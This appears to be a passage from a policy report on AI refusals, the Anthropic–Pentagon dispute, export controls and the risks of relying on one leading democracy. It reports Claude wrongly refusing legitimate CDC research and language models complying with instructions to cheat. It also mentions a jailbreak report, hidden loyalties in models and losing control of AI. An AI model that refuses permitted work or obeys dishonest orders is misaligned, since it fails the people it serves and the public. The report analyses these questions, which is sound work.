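Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, noted that nobody in the department had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the negotiations became public. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or change or switch off a model after delivery. This helped Anthropic in court, but it also meant that the contractual limits were weak, because the company might never have found out if the department had used Claude for mass surveillance.

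The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that Claude might fail the military at a critical moment. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges pointed to two episodes. In one, Claude turned down questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible military operation breached its terms. The California court read the second episode differently, finding only that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

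The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it fails to work as the government needs. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse tasks is manipulation, even when done with "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malice.

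The majority's reading could discourage companies from training AI to refuse unlawful orders, the safeguard that Davidson and colleagues consider the broadest. Such training also deliberately shapes what a model will do, and a defence secretary could apparently exclude the model for that reason, provided a court found the security concern reasonable.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

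The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState's account of the appeals ruling, however, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

Civilian agencies have meanwhile strengthened their ties with Anthropic. They can buy Claude at a 40% discount under an agreement announced on 27 October, and Anthropic counts about 500 federal, state and local government organisations as users, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

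### What other companies did

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said these protections were stronger than Anthropic's and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

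Critics doubt that the limits will work. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the limits may not prevent mass domestic surveillance, and The Intercept (2026) points out that the public has no proof of what the deal prevents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the department already reflected the company's principles "in law and policy". If the contract mainly repeats existing law, it adds little protection against surveillance that is already legal. Altman also told employees that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt.

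The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Some people and companies resisted the wider boycott. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026).

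Anthropic's refusal therefore gained time and publicity but did not deprive the military of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, shortly before the designation, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Two months later, the department had eight other suppliers. It also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed.

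Anthropic could afford to lose the department as a customer. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The boycott was a much bigger threat to the company because it put at risk its trade with every business that also worked for the military. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in.

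### Rules for models

A model can refuse an order that its maker doesn't know about. In January 2026, Anthropic set out how it wants Claude to behave in an 84-page "constitution". *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) describes the document as an attempt to instil good judgment instead of a fixed list of rules. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to serve the same purpose as refusals by soldiers and officials.

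Claude's constitution forbids any help with the most extreme and flagrant seizures of power. In less obvious cases, Claude has to consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account. These rules apply to Anthropic's general models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit them. The military uses a dedicated version called Claude Gov, so the public text is not proof that it would refuse the same orders as the general models.

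OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says its models should never facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance", and it promises not to allow uses that risk "eroding participation in civic processes". These commitments would cover a scheme to keep opponents from voting. They apply less clearly to a general who asks for help planning a coup, though other rules against violence and illegal acts might cover that request.

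*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would rely on law instead of a company's idea of legitimacy. It warns about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. It proposes that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Punishing whoever gave an illegal order, the alternative, comes too late if the order succeeds in removing the courts.

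Earlier legal scholars expected programmers to translate each law into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read laws and reason about them. Governments could then refuse to buy any AI agent that has not passed tests of whether it obeys the law. Imposing such rules on every model would be harder. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) argues that regulating the contents of documents like Anthropic's constitution would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech.

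### Do models actually refuse?

A few real refusals by AI models came up in the court cases, though none concerned a seizure of power. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The model had wrongly treated legitimate work as dangerous, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Military customers worry about this kind of error.

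Models can also make the opposite error, obeying when many people would refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people and language models were instructed to cheat on tasks where cheating paid. When told to cheat fully, the models complied far more often than people did. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The experiments involved small sums and models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to a plot against an election. They are still a reason not to assume that a model will refuse everything a decent official would.

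A model could refuse every unlawful order in a test and still obey some later. A model that obeys 1 in 100 unlawful orders would have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 orders in a test (0.99 to the power of 300). A plotter who could reword an order 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting that model to obey at least once, if each attempt were independent. A plotter could also divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. One copy of the model might list the staff who had objected to a policy, another might draft letters transferring them, and a third might update the building passes.

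Making the model quicker to refuse would block more unlawful orders but also more lawful ones. Suppose a ministry's AI receives 100,000 orders, one of which is unlawful, and it wrongly refuses 0.1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders and, at best, one unlawful order. Officials who saw that nearly every refusal was a mistake would soon demand a way to override refusals, which a plotter could also use.

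### Hard cases

**Contested legality.** Lawyers have argued for decades about when an American president may use force without Congress's approval. If a model had to settle that question before helping with a raid abroad, it would either refuse operations that courts would have allowed or accept whatever the president's lawyers told it. Military law offers a partial answer. American soldiers must presume that an order is lawful, but obedience is no defence if the order was plainly criminal. A model could likewise refuse plainly criminal orders, such as firing on a peaceful crowd, and in doubtful cases ask for a written legal justification and send a copy to an independent inspector.

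**Emergencies.** A delay can kill people if missiles are on their way, but a plotter can also invent an emergency to rush an order through. A useful test is which mistake people could undo. The damage is permanent if an air defence system wrongly holds fire, so it should act first and let investigators review the decision later. Police can correct a model's wrongful refusal to arrest legislators by making the arrests themselves the next day with a judge's warrant.

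**Laws that the leader has rewritten.** A model that followed only the current law would have helped Erdoğan with most of his changes to the Turkish courts. *Perfectly Transparent*, by drew337494, quotes OpenAI as saying that its Pentagon contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". Tying the contract to today's laws would protect against a leader who later weakened them, but it could also stop a freely elected legislature from changing its mind. Anthropic tells Claude that its support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This would cover the Turkish case better, but it relies on a company's view of which laws deserve obedience.

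As a compromise, a model could generally follow new laws but decline to help with certain changes, such as cancelling elections or letting the executive dismiss judges, until a court that existed before the change had approved them. However, the leader might already control that court, as Orbán came to control Hungary's.

### Whether companies should have a veto

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that nobody elected Anthropic. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but opposes letting the supplier of a critical system keep control over lawful military uses. Katsas similarly wrote that balancing the risks is the job of the president and the defence secretary.

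However, when one company refuses to sell, a government can buy from another. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The objection to such refusals is stronger when there are fewer suppliers. If one company had the only model good enough to defend the country's networks, its refusal would amount to a veto over national policy. With eight willing competitors, a refusal is easy to justify but does little to restrain the government.

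Several companies insisting on the same limits could restrain a government more than one company could, but they would be making public policy together without a vote. Congress could resolve this by writing the limits into law. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, criticises Congress for remaining largely absent from the dispute. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal at least makes the disagreement public, so voters and legislators can decide who was right.

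Companies may also want power for themselves. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect a company from a president who wanted to punish it, but also from a regulator with good reason to intervene. Anthropic's instruction that Claude should refuse even Anthropic is welcome, but Anthropic writes the instruction, trains the model and could change both. Outsiders would need to audit the training before they could rely on the instruction.

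### When a refusal becomes a decision

An AI model that can overrule a president might do so when the president is right. In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should give AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

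A model that refuses a government's request seems to stay well short of making the government's decisions itself. If it declines to draft an order postponing an election, it does not choose the date, and a human official can still write the order. Anthropic's constitution reflects this distinction by letting Claude object and decline to take part, but not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it.

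The distinction becomes less clear as people leave the government. If no human officials could draft the order, an AI model's refusal would block it. Officials also respond to a doubtful order in different ways, and everyone else can learn from their disagreement. Copies of one model would probably all respond the same way, so they could paralyse a ministry by refusing or help a coup by complying in every office at once.

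Using several suppliers and keeping some trained staff would reduce this danger. Governments could also let humans override a refusal, but only if several officials from different branches signed the override. The model would then prevent one person from acting alone, while people accountable to voters and courts would still make the final decision.

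## What other democracies depend on the United States for

Other democracies rely on the United States for AI and military protection. Until 2025, many also relied on it for money and diplomatic support to defend democracy at home. American voters, judges and companies can put limits on an American president, but people in other democracies have no vote in American elections, and their governments have little recourse in American courts.

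### Models, chips and data centres

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's records miss some chips, so the exact share is uncertain.

Other democracies are far behind on every measure in the table. The counts of language models and servers come from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a briefing from the bank MUFG. The shares of computing power come from a 2025 Epoch estimate that appears in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*.

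| | United States | China | Next in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable language models, 2025 | 104 | 62 | South Korea 9, Europe 6, UK 2 |
| Installed servers (millions) | 33.4 | 21.2 | UK 2.7, Germany 2.5, Japan 2.2 |
| Share of AI computing power | About 75% | About 10% | EU, then Norway and Japan |

Counting models overstates the importance of smaller producers, because a modest model counts as much as OpenAI's best. Poleg instead added up the computing power used to train the models on Epoch's list and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

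Other democracies could not easily turn to China instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Chinese law also obliges companies to cooperate with the state's security services. A democracy that switched to Chinese AI would depend on a government that is already autocratic.

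Building AI at home reduces the dependence less than it might seem. Gupta reports that 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers and all of the more than 38,000 AI chips in the government's programme are foreign. India has had a similar problem with French Rafale fighter jets. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. A country that buys a foreign AI model may not even know what the developer trained it to refuse.

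A supplier could also weaken a service without cutting it off. It could make the model slower or slightly less accurate, or offer only an older version. Gupta is most worried about this happening in wartime, when a short delay could matter and the customer might be unable to prove that anyone had caused it.

### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to American AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and offered trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both those defending computer systems and those attacking them. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently extended its Mythos programme to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, but they had access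 for less than two weeks.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to keep all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

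Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but left its older models available. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* reported that Amazon's cloud service confirmed Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models in every region. Customers therefore could not keep access by using a data centre in their own country. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

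The order followed a warning from Amazon. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher had reported a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

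Outsiders could not judge who was right. Three days later, Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was still secret and that a security researcher who had seen the work considered it defensive. One report suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had never raised this. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* noted that Trump's executive order on reviewing new models, signed ten days earlier, had made participation voluntary.

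The government restored access for American organisations first. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies on a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities.

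OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 without a public order. It announced the model on 26 June but offered it only to a small group, 20 according to The Stack, whose names it had shared with the government. The Next Web (2026) reported that the administration had asked for a staggered release and approved customers one by one, and called this the first American frontier launch with a government-managed access list. The administration later dropped this restriction as well.

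Allied governments could do little but wait. Winter-Levy describes them as scrambling to respond. Some want to build their own models, while others hope to gain leverage through the chip supply chain.

The shutdown probably did limited damage because Fable had been public for only three days, customers could return to older models, and the controls lasted 18 days. A tax office that had spent years building its work around one model would have had much more trouble. The episode is strong evidence that the president can already cut allies off with no notice and little explanation, but because the administration gave a security reason, it reveals little about how an autocratic American government would treat them.

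Foreign users may also have benefited from Anthropic's inability to check nationality, because it meant the ban hurt American customers too, giving the administration a domestic reason to end it quickly. If companies learn to verify where their users come from, a future president could cut off one country without Americans noticing.

### Military protection and intelligence

Since the Second World War, the United States has based its closest alliances partly on shared democratic values. *America Walks Away from Global Democracy* (Carothers, 2026) argues that this produced unusual trust, and that the Trump administration now judges allies mainly by what they can do for American security and business in the near term. In May 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an audience in Asia that durable partnerships do not rest on "idealistic values".

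Ukraine has felt the change most directly. The administration has at times paused military aid and intelligence sharing, and has not sought new military aid. In July 2026, Trump said he would let Ukraine build Patriot missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, but reversed the decision within the month. Taiwan still has official American support, though Trump has suggested he might negotiate with Beijing over a planned $14 billion arms sale to the island.

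A country at war may also depend on American companies. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. Gupta explains that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there. In 2026, the American company Planet Labs began withholding satellite images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request, releasing them only case by case. Journalists and foreign governments that relied on those images lost an independent way to check American accounts of the war.

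Musk made a private decision, Planet Labs agreed to a request, and Anthropic obeyed an order. In each case a foreign customer loses the service, but legal limits on the US government would prevent only some of these interruptions. American ownership can also make infrastructure a target. During the same war, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also served customers who had no part in the fighting.

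### Support for democracy abroad

For fifty years, presidents of both parties made supporting democracy abroad an aim of American foreign policy. They often put other interests first, but Carothers judges that the United States was still a major net contributor to democracy. It was the largest provider of democracy aid, which it distributed mainly through USAID (its development agency), the State Department and the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that began work in 1983.

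Within six months of returning to office, the Trump administration ended close to 90% of this aid. It closed USAID, dismissed many of the staff in the State Department's democracy bureau, and told the rest to support right-wing political forces in Europe. New governments that might once have received American help now get less. Carothers cites Bangladesh, Nepal and Syria as examples, and says the administration has made no effort to support Hungary's new government.

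The aid's effect on democracy is hard to measure. Donors often choose countries that are already opening up, which makes aid look effective, or countries in trouble, which makes it look useless. The average country's V-Dem score barely changed in 2025, so there was no immediate global collapse after the cuts, but one year is a short time in which to judge their effect. If a country loses its election monitors, for instance, the damage may not appear until the next election.

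Diplomatic pressure may have mattered as much as money. Before Brazil's 2022 election, the Biden administration worked to prevent a possible coup by officers sympathetic to the president, Jair Bolsonaro. When Brazil later prosecuted Bolsonaro for plotting a coup, Trump punished the country with high tariffs, but a court still convicted Bolsonaro. The Trump administration also raised no objection when Turkey detained and prosecuted Ekrem İmamoğlu, President Erdoğan's main rival. In 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to avoid commenting on whether foreign elections were fair.

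In some countries the United States now works against democracy, according to Carothers. Trump openly backs candidates in foreign elections, some of them hostile to democracy, and publicises his own undemocratic behaviour, which other leaders can copy. The United States has also become a weaker model for other countries. Pew Research Center finds that most Americans think their democracy used to be a good example.

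### How a great power's fortunes affect other regimes

In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky traces the twentieth century's largest waves of regime change to hegemonic shocks, meaning the sudden rise or decline of a great power.

A rising power can spread its type of government by imposing it through force (coercion), by rewarding the countries that adopt it, through trade, aid or protection (inducement), or by succeeding so visibly that others copy it (emulation). A declining power loses all three kinds of influence.

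| Shock | How it spread regimes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | Mainly emulation of the United States | More than a dozen new European states adopted democratic institutions, but the wave later collapsed |
| Great Depression | German inducement and emulation of Germany, then coercion | Fascism spread while American democracy lost prestige |
| Second World War | American aid and occupation; Soviet coercion | Democracy in western Europe and Japan; communism in eastern Europe |
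| Soviet collapse | The end of Soviet coercion and patronage | Democracy in eastern Europe and a temporary surge in sub-Saharan Africa |

Democratic waves tend to recede, a pattern Gunitsky calls democratic overstretch. A shock pushes many countries into democracy before they have the institutions to sustain it, and some of these democracies fail once the outside pressure fades.

Gunitsky tested the theory statistically in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), using data from 1900 to 2000. The main measure was the yearly change in the US share of the power held by the leading states. The analysis controlled for other influences, such as a country's income, its past regimes and whether its neighbours were democracies. Countries were more democratic after the American share had grown and less democratic after the Soviet share had grown. They were also less democratic after Nazi Germany's share had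 grown, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two versions in the article's supplement, *Robustness Checks*.

In one version, the coefficient for the American share was 2.56, with a standard error of 0.70. If the share is a fraction between 0 and 1, a gain of five percentage points in one year went with a democracy score only about 0.13 points higher (0.05 × 2.56), on a scale from −10 to 10, but gains that averaged five points a year for five years went with a score about 0.84 points higher.

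The evidence is thinner than the 7,144 observations suggest. Each observation is one country in one year, but the American share is the same for every country in a given year, so the data contain only about a hundred different values of that share. The largest changes in it cluster around a few events. Economic crises could also explain some of the pattern, because they often hit several countries at once and leave autocrats with less money to buy loyalty.

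Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, reviewer Kyle Lascurettes points out that most of the fall in Soviet power came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments had begun to collapse. Gunitsky replied that reforms inside the Soviet Union may well have caused the shock, but that it affected other countries much as earlier shocks had. Some waves began without such a shock. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, attributes the revolutions of 1848 and the Arab uprisings of 2011 mainly to protest that spread from country to country.

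Gunitsky's cases concern great powers that gained or lost strength, whereas the United States has become less democratic while remaining very strong. His theory suggests that American influence would change direction instead of disappearing. Trump's tariffs on Brazil resemble a negative form of inducement, and leaders who copy his methods are practising emulation. But democratic decline could also weaken the country, a possibility Carothers raises in an essay on American power. The outcome is still uncertain.

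AI could also produce a hegemonic shock. If one country gained a large lead in AI and its economy and army grew much faster than everyone else's, the theory predicts that other countries would move towards whatever type of government it had at the time, whether democratic or autocratic.

### How much democratic weight rests on one country

V-Dem publishes a version of its Liberal Democracy Index that weights each country by the size of its economy, which roughly indicates how much of the world's economic power democracies hold. Nord and colleagues report that this average peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has since fallen by more than 36%, to about 0.38. They attribute the sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 to the United States, whose score fell about three times as far as the next country's, according to V-Dem.

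One country can move the average so much because the average is weighted by economic output. If the United States produces a quarter of the world's output, the 0.18 fall in its score in 2025 would lower the weighted average by 0.045 (0.25 × 0.18). If all 179 countries counted equally, the same fall would lower the average by only 0.001. A further drop in the American score, from 0.57 to 0.30, would lower the weighted average by almost another 0.07.

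The decline since 2000 partly reflects China's economic growth, because the average falls when an autocracy's economy grows faster than the rest of the world's, even if no country becomes less democratic. The index shows that no group of small democracies could easily make up for the loss of the United States, but it does not measure dependence directly because it does not record who supplies whom with weapons or AI.

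### What the United States needs from others

American AI companies also depend on other countries, above all for chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all of the computing power behind notable AI models comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan. If its factories stopped, American companies would soon struggle to expand, however many data centres they owned. But Taiwan relies on the United States for protection against China, so threatening to withhold chips would be very risky for Taiwan.

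The companies also need foreign workers and customers. When Lutnick began to ease the June controls, he restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees before he did so for any foreign government. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors might worry about a government that could switch off its products. The companies lose money when Washington blocks a sale, which makes them allies of their foreign customers. But they have to obey the US government, and Anthropic shut down its models within hours.

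The United States also benefits from its alliances, and a president who treats allies badly may lose some of their cooperation. That loss would come slowly, while allies would feel a cut in intelligence sharing or AI access at once. Their position is strongest where withdrawing cooperation would hurt the United States just as quickly, so Winter-Levy sees value in supply-chain leverage in almost every future.

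## One leading democracy or several: how the risks compare

If other democracies became strong enough to manage without the United States, the failure of American democracy would harm them less. But each new power could also start a war, lose control of an AI system or build a weapon that killed millions. A simple probability model can show how both dangers change with the number of powers. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

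### The chance that every leading democracy fails

Suppose each leading democracy has a 10% chance, p, of turning autocratic during the decades in which powerful AI arrives. A world that relies on one leading democracy then has a 10% chance of ending up with none. If there are n leading democracies and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is pⁿ. For three democracies, this is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

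Democracies often decline together, as they did in the 1930s. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) reports that almost 40% of the world's people live in countries becoming more autocratic, compared with about 5% in countries becoming more democratic. A few populous countries account for much of the 40%, but the decline affects every region.

Suppose each of n leading democracies has a probability p of failing, and a fraction b of that risk comes from a shared cause that would bring them all down at once. The chance that all of them fail is then about bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ. If n is 3, p is 10% and b is 0.3, the shared cause contributes 3%. Each democracy also has a separate 7% risk, so the chance that all three fail separately is 0.03%. The total is about 3%, which is well below the 10% risk with one leading democracy but thirty times the 0.1% risk with three that fail independently.

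| Leading democracies | All failures independent | 30% have a shared cause | 80% have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3% | 8% |

With a shared cause, most of the benefit comes from the second democracy. Adding more cannot reduce the risk below bp, so beyond two or three, tackling the shared cause would be more useful than adding another.

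### Whether AI is the shared cause

AI could strain every democracy at the same time. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson gives about a 50% chance that AI will begin to improve itself in a runaway loop within five years. If events then moved ten times faster, a government that took a day to decide would in effect be taking ten. Every democracy would be tempted to give one leader the power to act quickly, and its leader could use AI workers that obeyed completely.

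This could push b well above 0.3. But a shared strain counts towards b only if it brings down all the democracies together. The Great Depression hit Germany, Britain and the United States, but only Germany's democracy collapsed. Democracies also have different constitutions and election dates, and one that saw a neighbour fail might have time to strengthen its own laws.

Dependence on a single supplier makes shared failures more likely. If three governments used the same American model, one hidden loyalty in that model could compromise all of them. Using different suppliers would make their failures more independent, even if the number of democracies stayed the same.

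Davidson would prefer democracies to respond by using AI to speed up their own decisions. For example, Britain and Germany could each explain their needs to an AI system, and the two systems could negotiate a draft arms agreement within a day for human leaders to accept or reject. Faster decisions would weaken the case for handing power to one person. However, if many democracies used the same AI negotiator, a flaw in it would be another way for them all to fail together.

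### Survivors have to be strong enough to hold out

In the model so far, any surviving democracy can keep democracy going. That assumption is doubtful because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. An autocratic United States might cut the other democracies off from AI, threaten them or interfere in their elections.

Suppose again a 3% chance of a shared failure and a 7% chance that the United States fails separately. If the other democracies have a 25% chance of holding out against an autocratic America, the total risk is about 8.3% (3% + 7% × 0.75). If they have a 75% chance, it falls to about 4.8%. Three democracies of very unequal strength may therefore be only slightly safer than one. Strengthening the existing democracies could help more than adding another weak one.

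### More powers, more possible catastrophes

Suppose each power with advanced AI has a 5% chance, q, of causing a global catastrophe, for example by releasing an engineered virus or losing control of its AI. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n powers causes one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Powers | All leading democracies fail (p = 10%, b = 0.3) | At least one power causes a catastrophe (q = 5%) |
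|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 3% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 3% | 22.6% |

If both outcomes are equally bad and every power is a democracy, the combined risk is lowest with two powers. A second power is worth having if q is below about 7%, but a third is worth having only if q is below about 0.5%. The case for a third is stronger if the survivors need to join forces to hold out. Because China already counts as a power in the right-hand column but not in the left, adding a second democracy would in practice raise the risk of a catastrophe from 9.8% to 14.3%.

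The value of q would probably change with the number of powers. If racing led three powers to take more risks and q rose to 8%, the chance of a catastrophe would be 22%. They might instead restrain one another, but q would have to fall to about 1.7% for them to be as safe as one power with a q of 5%. People who favour a strong American lead therefore tend to emphasise the risk of racing, while those who favour several strong democracies tend to emphasise the risk that the leading power itself fails.

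### The case for a strong American lead

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI by securing its supply chain, building bigger systems quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the proposal at length in *The Hopium Wars*.

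In his January 2026 essay, Amodei adds that nuclear weapons might not deter a country with far better AI, because it might find its rivals' submarines or disable the satellites they use to detect missile launches. He also doubts that a balance of power would be enough, because several autocracies might be unable to conquer one another but still use AI to repress their own people. A coalition with a large lead could contain them and limit that repression.

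Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, could be just as decisive.

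A lead could also give developers time for safety work. Suppose they need to pause for six months to check whether they can control a new system. With a two-year lead they would still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead they would fall four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to be unstable while the race is close, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage. He thinks that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on dangerous weapons.

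Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, also wants to build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue in *The Bitter Struggle* that the United States and its democratic allies must achieve preeminence in AI. But they consider the conflict within democracies, between security and liberty and between speed and caution, a deeper challenge than the contest with autocracies. Buchanan therefore adds the task of keeping AI from concentrating too much power in companies and the state, as GZERO Media describes it.

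### Problems with relying on a lead

Tegmark argues that an entente would almost guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would then neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if nobody can control the AI it produces. He would instead let countries develop AI tools that meet national safety standards, and hold back more general systems until their makers could show they were controllable. If Tegmark is right, pursuing a lead raises q for everyone. His argument is weaker if developers solve the control problem in time, which a long lead is meant to help them do.

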